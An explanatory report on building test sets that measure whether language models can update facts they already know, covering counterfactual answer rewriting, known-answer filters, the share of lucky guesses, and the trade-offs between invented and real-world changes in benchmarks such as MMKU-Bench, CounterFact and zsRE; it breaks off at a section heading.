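# Building Knowledge-Updating Test Sets by Rewriting the Answers to Existing Questions

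## What a knowledge-updating test measures and how answer rewriting works

A knowledge-updating test measures whether a language model can change the answer it already gives to a question. Researchers use such tests to compare ways of keeping a model current without retraining it from scratch. To build one, they need questions, the model's current answers, and replacement answers. Replacement answers are hard to find in large numbers, but having another language model invent them is an inexpensive solution. This technique, called counterfactual rewriting, changes only the answer and leaves the question as it was.

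### Facts stored in parameters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training also stores facts in the parameters as a by-product. For example, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) points out that a neural network's knowledge is spread across a great many parameters, where nobody can easily read it. An editor therefore can't correct a fact by overwriting a single field, as in a database.

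Facts are spread unevenly through a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and scrambled its internal representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect ran through the feed-forward modules in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that one can find a particular fact and change it directly.

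Models need updating because facts change after their training data ends. In an example from Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, a model whose data stops while Boris Johnson is British prime minister will not name Rishi Sunak. Training a replacement model fixes this but is expensive. The alternative is injection, which means any procedure that gives an existing model the new answers. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples that contain those answers. Knowledge editing changes or overrides single facts and is meant to leave the rest of the model unchanged. A third option is to supply a text containing the new fact along with the question, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, do not call this third option injection, because the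 fact never enters the model. This report does, because a test can compare all three.

### Updating a known fact and adding an unknown one

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test set of questions about pictures, distinguishes between injecting facts to update a model's knowledge and injecting facts to add unknown knowledge. In one case of knowledge updating, a model answers that a certain animal lives in Canada, and the injected fact, which places the animal in Germany, must replace that answer. In another case, the injected fact is the release date of a video game, announced after the model's training data ended. The model has no earlier date to replace, so the injection adds unknown knowledge.

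A model can score above zero on "unknown" items. Before any injection, the two models that Fu and colleagues studied got about 5% of these items right. The researchers attributed this to hallucination, in which a model produces a confident answer without knowing it.

Hou and colleagues consider learning unknown facts and updating known ones to be separate abilities that earlier work tended to conflate or leave out, and they built a test set for each. The set for unknown facts uses encyclopaedia pages that the model has shown no knowledge of or that postdate its training. The set for updates uses rewritten pages, such as one that attributes the game *Resident Evil Village* to an invented "Aetheris Studios" instead of Capcom. Updates need their own kind of test mainly because the model may still give the old answer, which can't happen with unknown facts. Only the second set therefore needs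 a count of how often the old answer appears. The researchers ask each simple recall question several times and mark the item as failed if the old answer, "Capcom" in this example, appears even once.

### What counts as a successful update

Researchers usually make three demands of an update. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call them efficacy, generalization and specificity in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. Here, *f* is the model before the update, *f′* is the model after it, *x* is the question and *y* is the new answer.

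- Efficacy: the updated model gives the new answer to the question, so *f′(x) = y*.
- Generalization: it gives the same new answer when someone rewords the question, so *f′(x′) = y* for any paraphrase *x′*.
- Specificity: it answers unrelated questions as it did before, so *f′(u) = f(u)* for any unrelated question *u*.

A method can meet one of these criteria perfectly and fail another badly. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the first layer of a fact-checking model, the model gave the intended verdict on every revised statement but on only 42% of equivalent wordings. Fine-tuning all the layers of a question-answering model changed every target answer, but also changed about a third of the model's other answers.

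Specificity is the hardest of the three to measure because no one can check every unrelated fact, and the result depends on which ones a tester picks. Meng and colleagues found that on one test set, which used random unrelated questions, all the methods they compared scored within about a point of the unedited model, including some that did serious damage. They then asked about close neighbours of the edited subject. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two of the methods also caused the model to place another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score on these neighbour questions from 78% to 40%. A good specificity score on random questions is therefore weak evidence that an update left other facts unchanged.

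### One question from start to finish

The habitat question shows how the rewriting method works. It comes from Encyclopedic VQA, an existing collection of questions about pictures of species and landmarks, where its original answer is "Canada".

1. **Filter.** Fu and colleagues put the question to both models under study and keep it only if both answer correctly. This is the known-answer filter. If a model had never said "Canada", a later "Germany" would show that it had learned something, but there would have been no old answer to update.

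2. **Rewrite.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the question and the original answer, which it may not use, and writes a short replacement of the same kind. One country takes the place of another. For the purposes of the test the animal now lives in Germany, and "Germany" is the new answer that counts as correct.

3. **Self-check.** A second language-model call compares the two answers. Had the rewrite come back as "the Canadian provinces", this call should notice that nothing had really changed and write a different answer.

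4. **Paraphrase.** The question gets a second wording. One version becomes the injection item, which teaches the new answer, and the other becomes the test item, which the model does not see until the end. The two versions also carry different pictures.

5. **Human review.** Three annotators look over the material for faulty edited answers, unclear questions and pictures that do not fit.

6. **Injection.** The model now receives "Germany" by whichever method is on trial. Fine-tuning, in this case, passes over the injection items six times.

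7. **Scoring.** The tester puts the test item to the updated model and searches the reply for "Germany". A separate search looks for "Canada", and the share of replies across the whole set that still contain the original answer is the outdated rate.

After an injection, the model may give neither the old answer nor the new one. In the habitat case, several methods left it answering "South America". A low outdated rate can therefore mean that an injection removed the old answer without teaching the model the new one, so a tester has to read the outdated rate together with the rate of new answers.

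A rewriting model may use the same new answer too often, which can't be seen by checking items one at a time. Suppose it gives "Germany" as the new answer to half of the habitat questions. A model under test could then do well by answering "Germany" whenever it is asked where an animal lives, without having learned about any particular animal. The set's answer diversity is how widely the new answers spread over different values, and its guess baseline is the score a model can get from such patterns alone.

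### Where the method comes from

The oldest question set still in regular use, zsRE, was built to train systems that extract facts from text, not to test updating. Its crowd-written questions come from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017). De Cao and colleagues adopted it for editing in 2021 because it had human-written paraphrases, and they used the model's own lower-ranked guesses as the new answers. In the same year, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used a method closer to today's. It kept the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the accompanying passage, and tested whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. The main procedure replaced each answer with another of the same type, and only questions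 the model had first answered correctly were scored. In 2022, Meng and colleagues released CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records whose false answers come from other facts with the same relation, so that one city replaces another. They wanted harder targets, since it is easy to make a model give an answer it already ranks fairly high. Later work used language models to write the supporting text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) still swapped one name for another of the same type, but had ChatGPT invent the evidence for the new answer. In *AKEW* (2024), ChatGPT wrote a paragraph for each CounterFact-style update and checked the paragraph against the update, and then people removed the failures.

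Some work also has the language model choose the false answer. *CiPO* (2026), which is about making models forget things, includes a prompt that gives the model a question and its true answer and instructs it to write a plausible wrong answer no longer than the true one. Hou and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite whole pages so that the invented facts agree with one another. Swapping an answer for another of the same type requires a type label for every answer and a stock of replacements, and Longpre and colleagues said their method worked best when the answers were easily classified names, dates and numbers. Even for those answers, human graders could recover the intended answer from 82% of the passages with a same-type swap, compared with 91% of the originals. A language model can consider the question when it picks a replacement, but it may not pick well.

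*EngramEdit* (2026) still uses two older sets, CounterFact and zsRE. In its version of zsRE, the target of the edit is the factual answer supplied with the question, while in CounterFact the target is a false answer. A model may already give the true answer before any edit. Meng and colleagues recorded 22% on their zsRE task for an unedited model. High scores on the two sets therefore measure different things, and only a test with a known original answer and a different new one measures updating in the sense used here.

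### MMKU-Bench

*MMKU-Bench*, a poster at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, applies answer rewriting at scale and to questions with pictures. Fu and colleagues built it because work on models that handle both images and text had focused on adding new knowledge and neglected updating facts that change after a model has learned them. They wanted to know whether current methods can make such updates, whether updating is harder or easier than adding, and whether a model can use a fact injected through a picture to answer a text-only question, or the reverse. They invented the updates because real ones with suitable pictures are scarce.

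The set holds 25,792 entries and more than 49,000 images. Updates make up 52.28% of the entries, or roughly 13,500. The rest is unknown knowledge, which comes from comparing copies of Wikipedia from February and November 2025. Plants, birds and buildings dominate the updates, while the unknown knowledge is mostly about celebrities, films and sport. Subject matter could therefore explain some of any gap in results between the two groups, and the design doesn't rule this out.

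All the results come from two open models, InternVL2.5-8B (December 2024, about 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025, about 7 billion parameters). The models are close in age and size, which makes the comparison between them fair but means the results cover only a small part of the range of models in use.

Suppose one of these models said "Canada" before the injection and now passes the test by answering "Germany" to a question with a new wording and picture. The model may have replaced the fact, or it may have learned which reply to give to this sort of question while keeping the old fact. A correct new answer therefore may not show that the fact was replaced. Gu and colleagues show an edited model that gave the new answer "DC Universe" to an open question but went back to its original "New Gods" when offered both as options. Ordinary scoring would have counted that edit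 as a success.

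## Deciding between invented changes and real ones

The builder of a knowledge-updating test first has to choose between inventing changes, as Fu and colleagues did for MMKU-Bench, and collecting facts that really changed. Invented changes are easier to produce and control, while real ones are closer to what a model in use has to learn.

### What invented changes offer

Test builders can invent a change for every answered question they have, but usable real changes can be scarce. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, has one part with invented changes and another with real ones. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the real part yields at most 96 edits that don't overlap.

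Inventing the changes also lets the builder choose facts the model already knows, by applying the known-answer filter before changing anything. With real changes, the builder can't choose which facts change, and the model may never have learned the old values.

Finally, an invented answer can't have been in the training data as a fact. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives this as the reason for using counterfactual edits. With real changes, researchers have to check whether a model already knows the new answer. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) removed every real-world item that any of its three models could already answer. Such checks go out of date as newer models are trained on more text. Zheng and colleagues point out that the real changes in MQuAKE date from 2021 to 2023 and have since entered the training data of newer models. Builders can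 add fresh changes, but this takes a lot of work and makes it harder to compare models whose training data ends at different times.

This protection is incomplete. In the habitat example, the model was trained on no text stating that the animal lives in Germany, but it was trained on a great deal of text about Germany. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) warn in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* that a model's prior knowledge of the new answer can distort the result.

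### What invented changes leave out

Fu and colleagues concede that counterfactual editing may introduce distribution shifts, meaning that the test items may differ systematically from the updates a model would receive in use. A model's test score may therefore not reflect how well it handles those updates. They accepted this risk because real updates with pictures are scarce, and they name a test closer to real updates as future work.

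The subjects of MMKU-Bench's updates have few attributes that change. They fall into 156 types, only one of which is labelled "Human Related". The others include plants, birds, churches, fjords, volcanoes and lichens, because the updates cover the same species and landmarks as Encyclopedic VQA. A species may shift its range over decades, but a medieval church will never have a different architect. Fu and colleagues introduce their work with a question about what position a person holds, which can change, but politicians, companies and sports teams appear in the other half of the set, among the unknown knowledge.

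A fact that never changes is often one that many other facts depend on. Zheng and colleagues estimated how firmly training has fixed a fact by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both its subject and its original answer. In the invented part of MQuAKE, 38.43% of facts have at least 1,000 such pages, compared with 10.16% in CounterFact. After fine-tuning on invented changes to these widely repeated facts, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. A low score partly reflects a flaw in the test, because some invented changes leave related questions without a clear answer. For example, one change moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, which makes it unclear how to answer a question about the likely winners of the 2028 European Football Championship. Far fewer facts depend on where an obscure moth lives, and many MMKU-Bench updates probably conflict less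 with other facts.

Invented changes also lack the text that surrounds real ones. When Queen Elizabeth II died, news articles reported the death and the accession of Charles III, and readers could work out that Scotland had a new head of state too. The animal's invented move from Canada to Germany has no such reports to explain how it got there or what became of the Canadian population. Everything else the model has read about the animal still places it in Canada.

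### Collecting real changes

The usual way to find real changes is to compare two dated copies of Wikipedia or of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Norway, capital, Oslo". Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) automated this comparison in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* to build a test set, WikiBigEdit. Their program separates changed triples from unchanged ones and discards unclear cases, such as a subject and relation with several possible objects. To test specificity, it pairs each changed fact with a similar fact whose answer should stay the same. GPT-3.5 then turns the triples into questions, and GPT-4o-mini rewords them, sometimes in the voice of a pirate or a detective. A last filter checks that each question names the right subject and doesn't reveal the answer. Eight intervals between February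 and July 2024 produced 506,035 question-answer pairs, and the five models tested left 82% of them unsolved.

*WikiFactDiff* (2024) compares snapshots of Wikidata from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. It labels each fact as new, obsolete or static, which lets a tester separate replacements from additions. EvolvingQA and EvoWiki are also built on snapshots. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoWiki as sorting knowledge into stable, evolved and uncharted.

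A change in Wikipedia or Wikidata doesn't always reflect a change in the world, as *TemporalWiki* (2022) cautions. When the MQuAKE researchers compared Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023, most of the differences came from reclassification. The *Encyclopédie*, for example, had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The researchers therefore chose six relations by hand, such as head of government, where a difference was likely to reflect a real event. WikiBigEdit's automatic process has no such step, and its questions include one about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Somebody added or corrected that entry in 2024, but the fact didn't change. WikiBigEdit's half-million pairs therefore include many that don't update anything a model could have learned earlier.

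Using dated facts can avoid this problem. For WikiUpdate, the real-world part of *AKEW*, the researchers used the start and end times that Wikidata records for many facts. They grouped triples by subject and relation, then compared the latest object with the one in force just before 1 April 2021. If the two differed, as with Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak, they counted the change as a real update. They used the opening summaries of the relevant Wikipedia pages as the text to inject, and checked them in the same way as the invented paragraphs.

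In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tied each fact to a dated news article. Their test set, CLARK, began with Wikidata facts that had at least two values between November 2021 and April 2024. Crowd workers confirmed an English article for each value. The set contains 1,174 triples across 10 relations, along with 1,149 articles and 1,409 questions. Using real articles preserves the text around a change, but the human labour keeps the set small. The researchers also added 100 invented conversations between simulated people whose jobs and hobbies change, because natural news gave them too little control over the reasoning that a question requires.

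Jiang and colleagues built MMEVOKE, a set of 9,422 items with pictures, from CNN news and Wikipedia entries that appeared from 2024 onwards. They kept popular items, had GPT-4o summarise each one and write a question, searched Google for a second picture, and reviewed the images by hand at about 10 seconds per item. Most items concern new things, such as the Xiaomi SU7 car, and the two models they studied, both from 2023, answered about 5% correctly before being updated. MMEVOKE shows that real picture-based facts can be collected by the thousand, but few come with an old answer to replace. This supports the reason Fu and colleagues gave for inventing their updates.

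### Whether results carry over to real changes

AKEW made an early side-by-side comparison of invented and real changes in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. The table shows the percentage of successful edits for GPT-J, one of these models. The invented changes come from CounterFact and the real ones from WikiUpdate. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. ROME and MEMIT alter the parameters where the fact seems to be stored, and they can't take free text as input. IKE supplies the new fact along with the question.

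| Method | Single fact, invented | Single fact, real | Full text, invented | Full text, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 91.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 99.6 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 99.8 | – | – |
| IKE | 89.6 | 99.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 |

The single-fact results are mixed. Fine-tuning did far worse on real changes, but IKE did better on them. Results also depended on the model. With Mistral 7B, for example, ROME fell from 76.0% on invented changes to 24.0% on real ones. The gap was clearer when the researchers had ChatGPT break each text into triples and injected all of them. ROME and MEMIT then succeeded on about 16% of the invented changes and 2% of the real ones.

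AKEW concludes that real updates are harder than invented ones, but the texts describing them also differed. The texts for real updates were longer and contained more facts. ChatGPT wrote the texts for invented updates, which may have made them easier for a language model to use. The gap in difficulty could therefore come from these differences and not from whether the changes were real.

Gao and colleagues made a more useful comparison in 2026. They built a set called FictBio from kinds of change that really happen, such as a new chief executive or a moved headquarters. Where the new answer was a person, they replaced the real successor with a fictional one whom the model couldn't have read about. They compared FictBio with the invented part of MQuAKE, which includes changes as odd as making Swedish the official language of Japan. A language model wrote a background story for each change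 in both sets.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B, reasoning step by step, recalled 96.5% of the new facts in FictBio and 99.3% in MQuAKE. But when a question required the model to reason from the new fact, it scored 83.5% on FictBio and 27.1% on MQuAKE. Part of this gap exists because MQuAKE's questions are harder and can depend on up to four changed facts. On FictBio questions that needed two or three, the model scored only 37.5%.

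The choice of test set also changed which training method looked best. Gao and colleagues trained the model on multi-step questions, either with final answers alone or with written reasoning as well. On FictBio, answers alone scored higher, by 94.4% to 89.8%, and the lead grew to 99.0% against 58.3% on questions that needed several new facts. On MQuAKE, written reasoning scored higher, by 83.0% to 43.6%. The researchers found that step-by-step reasoning could lead the model to flag a change as implausible. In one case it gave the invented spouse of a historical figure, labelled the information "fictional" and reverted to what it had learned before the change.

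This is the best evidence that distribution shift matters. The ranking of methods changed here, which counts against the common defence that invented changes rank methods fairly, even if the scores are off, because every method faces the same items. But the effect may depend on the model. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama 3.1-70B's answers-only score on MQuAKE only from 84.8% to 78.3%, whereas Qwen3's fell from 89.0% to 43.6%.

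For some purposes, invented changes lead to the same conclusion as real ones. Thede and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred real edits when they applied them one after another. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, used MEMIT to make 20,877 invented edits from CounterFact. By the end, Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 51% of cases, about what guessing would give. They traced the failure to edits that enlarge the model's parameters, which makes later edits larger still. This failure depends on the number of edits, so an invented set can expose it just as well as a real one.

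### Giving an invented change a cause

A builder can make an invented change more realistic by explaining why it happened. Li, Zhang and colleagues argued for this in May 2026. They studied self-refutation, in which a model gives the new answer and then denies it. For example, an edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then say in the next sentence that it is in Paris.

To test whether editing damage was responsible, they took an unedited Qwen-2.5-7B, started its reply with the new fact and let the model continue. It contradicted the fact in 95.6% of cases. When they added a short story to the prompt, such as one in which a diplomatic agreement leads to the tower being dismantled and moved to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%. They concluded that an isolated fact conflicts with everything else the model has learned, whichever method injects it.

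The 95.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had taught the unedited model the change and it was right to contradict a false statement. A later experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that was given extra text about each change. When this text included the cause, Qwen refuted itself in 5.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% when it didn't. For Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 6.5% and 22.7%, and its accuracy on two-step questions was 67.0% with the cause and 14.8% without. They did not test models above 8 billion parameters.

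Gao and colleagues found something similar with larger models. Replacing their background stories with bare facts lowered scores on both sets of changes. In the training data, the copy given only a bare fact sometimes wrote that it would go along with the user's claim even though the claim conflicted with reality. A model trained on such responses learned to treat the change as a temporary assumption.

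For MMKU-Bench, this would mean explaining how the animal came to live in Germany. That is feasible for a habitat but harder for a church's architect, since no event today can change who designed the church. The story would have to describe a discovery, such as a document showing that the old attribution was wrong. Somebody would also have to check that each story agrees with the new answer. ROME and MEMIT can't take a story as input, so a builder who wants to include them still needs the fact on its own. A later section discusses whether a more plausible change also produces a deeper belief.

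### Matching the source to the purpose

Zheng and colleagues avoid both stale facts and contradictions by inventing future events. Their test set, ParallelEvents, describes elections, disasters and tournaments between 2030 and 2035, with 24,530 entities across 41 groups of connected facts. No model can have been trained on these events, and few of them contradict its training data. But people had to correct about 35% of the entities to keep the invented world consistent, and a newly invented event, such as a typhoon, has no original answer to replace.

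| Purpose of the test | Suitable source of change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare injection methods on thousands of facts the model already knows | Invented answers to existing questions, as in MMKU-Bench | Changes may be implausible and clash with related facts |
| See how well a model in use keeps up with the world | Recent dated facts or news, as in WikiUpdate and CLARK | Newer models may already know the changes |
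| Test the learning of facts with no earlier answer | New entities and events, as in MMEVOKE | Can't measure whether an old answer persists |
| Test whether a model can reason from an update | Realistic changes with fictional new answers and a background story, as in FictBio | Stories need writing and checking, and some methods can't use them |
| Compare models whose training data ends at different times | Invented future events, as in ParallelEvents | Needs much manual correction, and many facts have no old answer |

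## Choosing questions the model already answers correctly

The known-answer filter keeps only questions the model already answers correctly, so each invented change has an old answer to replace.

Without the filter, the outdated rate would be misleading. Suppose the original answer to the habitat question is Canada, but the model answers Alaska before the injection and Germany afterwards. The tester searches the second reply for "Canada", finds nothing, and records the old answer as gone, although the model never gave it. If the model answers only a fifth of the original questions correctly, the outdated rate would be about 20% before any injection.

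### The filter in MMKU-Bench

Fu and colleagues took their questions from *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from Wikipedia and two picture collections. It has 221,000 question-answer pairs about 16,700 species and landmarks, each with up to five pictures. The questions refer to "this monastery" or "this reptile" without naming it, so a model has to recognise the subject. They were hard for models in 2023, when PaLI, a leading Google model, answered 13.0% correctly.

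A question passed the filter only if InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both gave replies that exactly matched the original answer. Because of this selection, both models start with an outdated rate of 100%, so that figure isn't a separate measurement. The updates in the finished set equal about 6% of the pool, although later steps also discarded some items.

The filter used the pool's own questions, whereas the test items have new wordings and different pictures. A model may recognise a moth in one photograph and not in another. Results for the editing method WISE suggest that this matters. WISE barely changed the models' general abilities and taught them only about 6% of the new answers, yet one model gave the original answer in only 39% of its replies and the other in 46%. The edits may have disrupted the remaining replies, but the models may also have failed to give some of the original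 answers to the test items even before editing. A builder can check by running the test items on the unmodified model and reporting how often it gives the original answer.

Among the questions a model answers correctly, those that rely on one fact and have one answer are safer to use. About 25,000 questions in the pool have several right answers, such as the countries where a bird lives. A model that answers "Canada" may also have learned "the United States", but the test would track only one of the two. Another 22,000 questions combine two facts, so a changed answer doesn't show which fact was updated in the model.

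### What happens without a filter

Many tests of knowledge editing have used CounterFact and zsRE without checking whether the model gave the original answer before the edit. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, checked this for two models on 100 edits sampled from each set.

| | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: model held the original answer | 8% | 18% |
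| CounterFact: model already held the new answer | 0% | 2% |
| zsRE: model held the original answer | 38% | 58% |
| zsRE: model already held the new answer | 5% | 24% |

With samples of 100, each figure could be off by several points, but most of the CounterFact edits clearly weren't updates for either model, because they added a false fact where the model had no correct one. The same set is also a different test for each model, because the mix of updates and additions differs. On zsRE, Llama already held the new answer to about a quarter of the items, so an edit could succeed on those items without changing anything. The known-answer filter also largely removes this last problem, since a model that has just replied "Canada" is unlikely to hold the answer "Germany".

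The mixture affects some measures more than others. Rosati and colleagues mainly rated whole paragraphs that the edited models wrote. On that measure, updates were slightly harder than additions, but the difference was too small to change their conclusions. Short-answer tests, which most builders use, were much more sensitive to the mixture. Fine-tuning did up to 40% better when the model already held the new answer, or when the edit corrected a mistake, than when the edit added a new fact. The researchers recommend separating these cases in short-answer tests.

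### Why the same filter fails on zsRE

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), a later study of editing, kept only the CounterFact facts that each model could produce before the edit. It applied the same rule to the neighbouring facts used to measure specificity. Each unedited model therefore scored exactly 0% on the new answers and 100% on specificity, which gave every editing method the same starting point.

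The researchers couldn't limit zsRE to questions the model already answered correctly. Its prompts are questions, which models tend to answer in full sentences, whereas CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences that a model naturally completes with the answer. Llama 3's replies to zsRE began with "the" 4,902 times and with "a", "he" or "she" another 922 times, so a check of the first few tokens seldom found the answer. When the researchers also required correct answers about neighbouring facts, only 144 of 19,086 items remained. They dropped the filter for zsRE and measured specificity against the model's answers before the edit, right or wrong.

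Park and colleagues attribute the loss to the format of the replies, but their example does not clearly support this. When asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, the model replied in a full sentence, but it named Beijing Capital instead of the expected Beijing Nanyuan, so no matching rule would have accepted the reply. Still, Rosati and colleagues found that models held the original answer to 38% and 58% of their zsRE samples, which suggests that format explains much of the loss.

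A builder can avoid most of this trouble by telling the model to answer in a few words. The builder could also search the whole reply for the original answer, but this would accept a reply that listed five countries, including Canada. Strict matching is the better choice with a pool as large as Encyclopedic VQA, because the builder can spare a few wrongly rejected questions, whereas a wrongly admitted one stays in the test and affects every later score.

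### How many correct replies are guesses

A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Suppose it has learned the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and guesses the rest, with a 25% chance of being right each time. It guesses 175 of the other 700 correctly, so the filter keeps 475 questions, and the model guessed the answers to 37% of those.

If the builder asks every question twice and requires two correct replies, a guess has to succeed both times. The chance of this is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, provided that the guesses are independent. About 44 guessed questions now pass along with the 300 known ones, and the share of guesses drops to 13%. In general, if the model knows a share *k* of the pool, guesses correctly with probability *g*, and has to answer correctly *n* times, the share of guesses among the admitted items is

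(1 − *k*)*gⁿ* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*gⁿ*).

| Share of pool known | Chance a guess is right | Guesses after one correct reply | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 37% | 13% | 4% |
| 10% | 25% | 69% | 36% | 12% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% | 2% | under 1% |

Random choice has a 25% chance of being right on a question with four options. Open questions are usually harder to guess, but not always. A model is very unlikely to guess a church's architect, but it has a better chance of guessing which country an animal lives in, because a few large countries cover a good share of animal habitats. The table also shows that a pool of hard questions needs a stricter filter. When the model knows only a tenth of the answers, lucky guesses make up a large share of the questions that pass a single check, even if each guess is unlikely to be right.

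Correctly guessed questions bring back the problem the filter was meant to solve and also distort the starting point. In the first example, suppose the tester asks the same unchanged model the 475 admitted questions again. It repeats the 300 answers it knows and a quarter of its 175 lucky guesses, so it gives the original answer 72% of the time. The outdated rate would have fallen from 100% to 72% without any injection.

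### Why two models don't count as two independent checks

Fu and colleagues required correct replies from two models, which is a weaker check than two independent correct replies from the same model, because one model may have learned a fact that the other guesses. Suppose each model has learned the answers to 30% of the pool, both have learned the same 20% of the pool, and each guesses correctly a quarter of the time on the rest. Even with independent guesses, 22% of the admitted items are guesses for the first model, compared with 13% when a single model answers twice.

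The guesses are unlikely to be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models choosing wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and when they were more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the vote kept the errors that most of them shared.

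These studies measured shared wrong answers, whereas shared lucky guesses are what weaken a filter, but the same habits can produce both. Two models that associate snowy pictures with Canada will both be wrong about a Norwegian animal and both be right by luck about a Canadian one. If both models know the same 30% of the pool, as in the simple case, but the second repeats a lucky guess 60% of the time instead of 25%, guesses make up 26% of the admitted items. If it always repeats the guess, the second model removes no guesses. InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from different developers but are close in size and age, so the 13% figure is probably too optimistic for a pair like this.

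### Stricter filters

The easiest improvement is to ask the same model each question several times, with some randomness in its replies, to catch answers that vary between attempts. A builder should change the random seed and any worked examples in the prompt for each attempt. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together. No such groups appeared when the answers were drawn independently, but they did when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or the same worked examples. For multiple-choice questions, Ali counted an item as correct only if the model chose the right answer in every rotation of the options, which removed the effect of a preference for a particular letter on guesses.

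Repeating a question doesn't expose a guess that follows a rule. A model that assumes people with Swedish-sounding names were born in Sweden will say every time that Astrid Lindgren was born there. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that other researchers had often treated as facts the model knows. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts. In another check, they found 365 items about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

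Their own filter starts by rewording each question. An answer passes this step if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and a builder who needs the model's actual reply would have to require that the answer rank first. Rewording alone is not enough. When the researchers asked models about invented people, whose birthplaces no model could have known, they still collected 8,352 cases that passed the rewording test for GPT-2 XL and 9,224 for Llama 2 13B.

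Saynova and colleagues therefore added checks for particular shortcuts. They removed answers that share words with the subject's name, answers that the name makes likely, and answers that the wording suggests for any subject, such as "London" after "was born in". They also required the subject to be popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact. For GPT-2 XL, 191 facts passed all the checks.

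A builder can run a similar check on questions about pictures by leaving out the picture and seeing whether the model still answers "Canada". If it does, either the question's wording reveals the answer or the model says "Canada" about any animal. The wording could reveal the answer in Encyclopedic VQA, where about 175,000 of the 221,000 pairs have a question whose wording appears nowhere else in the pool and may therefore contain clues to the subject. The builder can also test the model on the pool's spare pictures, since a model that knows where the animal lives should give the same answer for several photographs of it.

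Gu and colleagues used a different check to prepare their experiment on whether edits change what a model believes. They asked Llama 3 a question and had it write a passage from memory supporting its answer. They then gave it the passage and asked the question again. They kept only the items where the two answers matched, and classed those answers as firm beliefs.

A firm but wrong belief can pass this check. Asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the model answered "Aubert" and wrote a passage about a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. The researchers kept this item. That was acceptable for their purpose, because they wanted whatever the model believed, but someone building an updating test would also have to compare the model's answer with the true one.

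A more basic weakness of the check is that models tend to agree with any passage in front of them. In the same study, the unedited model chose the dataset's answer 33.7% of the time without help and 88.5% when a passage supported it. A model that guessed "Canada" and then wrote a paragraph about Canadian forests would probably say "Canada" again after reading it. Rewording and shortcut checks are better evidence of knowledge because they don't supply the answer.

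### Famous subjects and ageing filters

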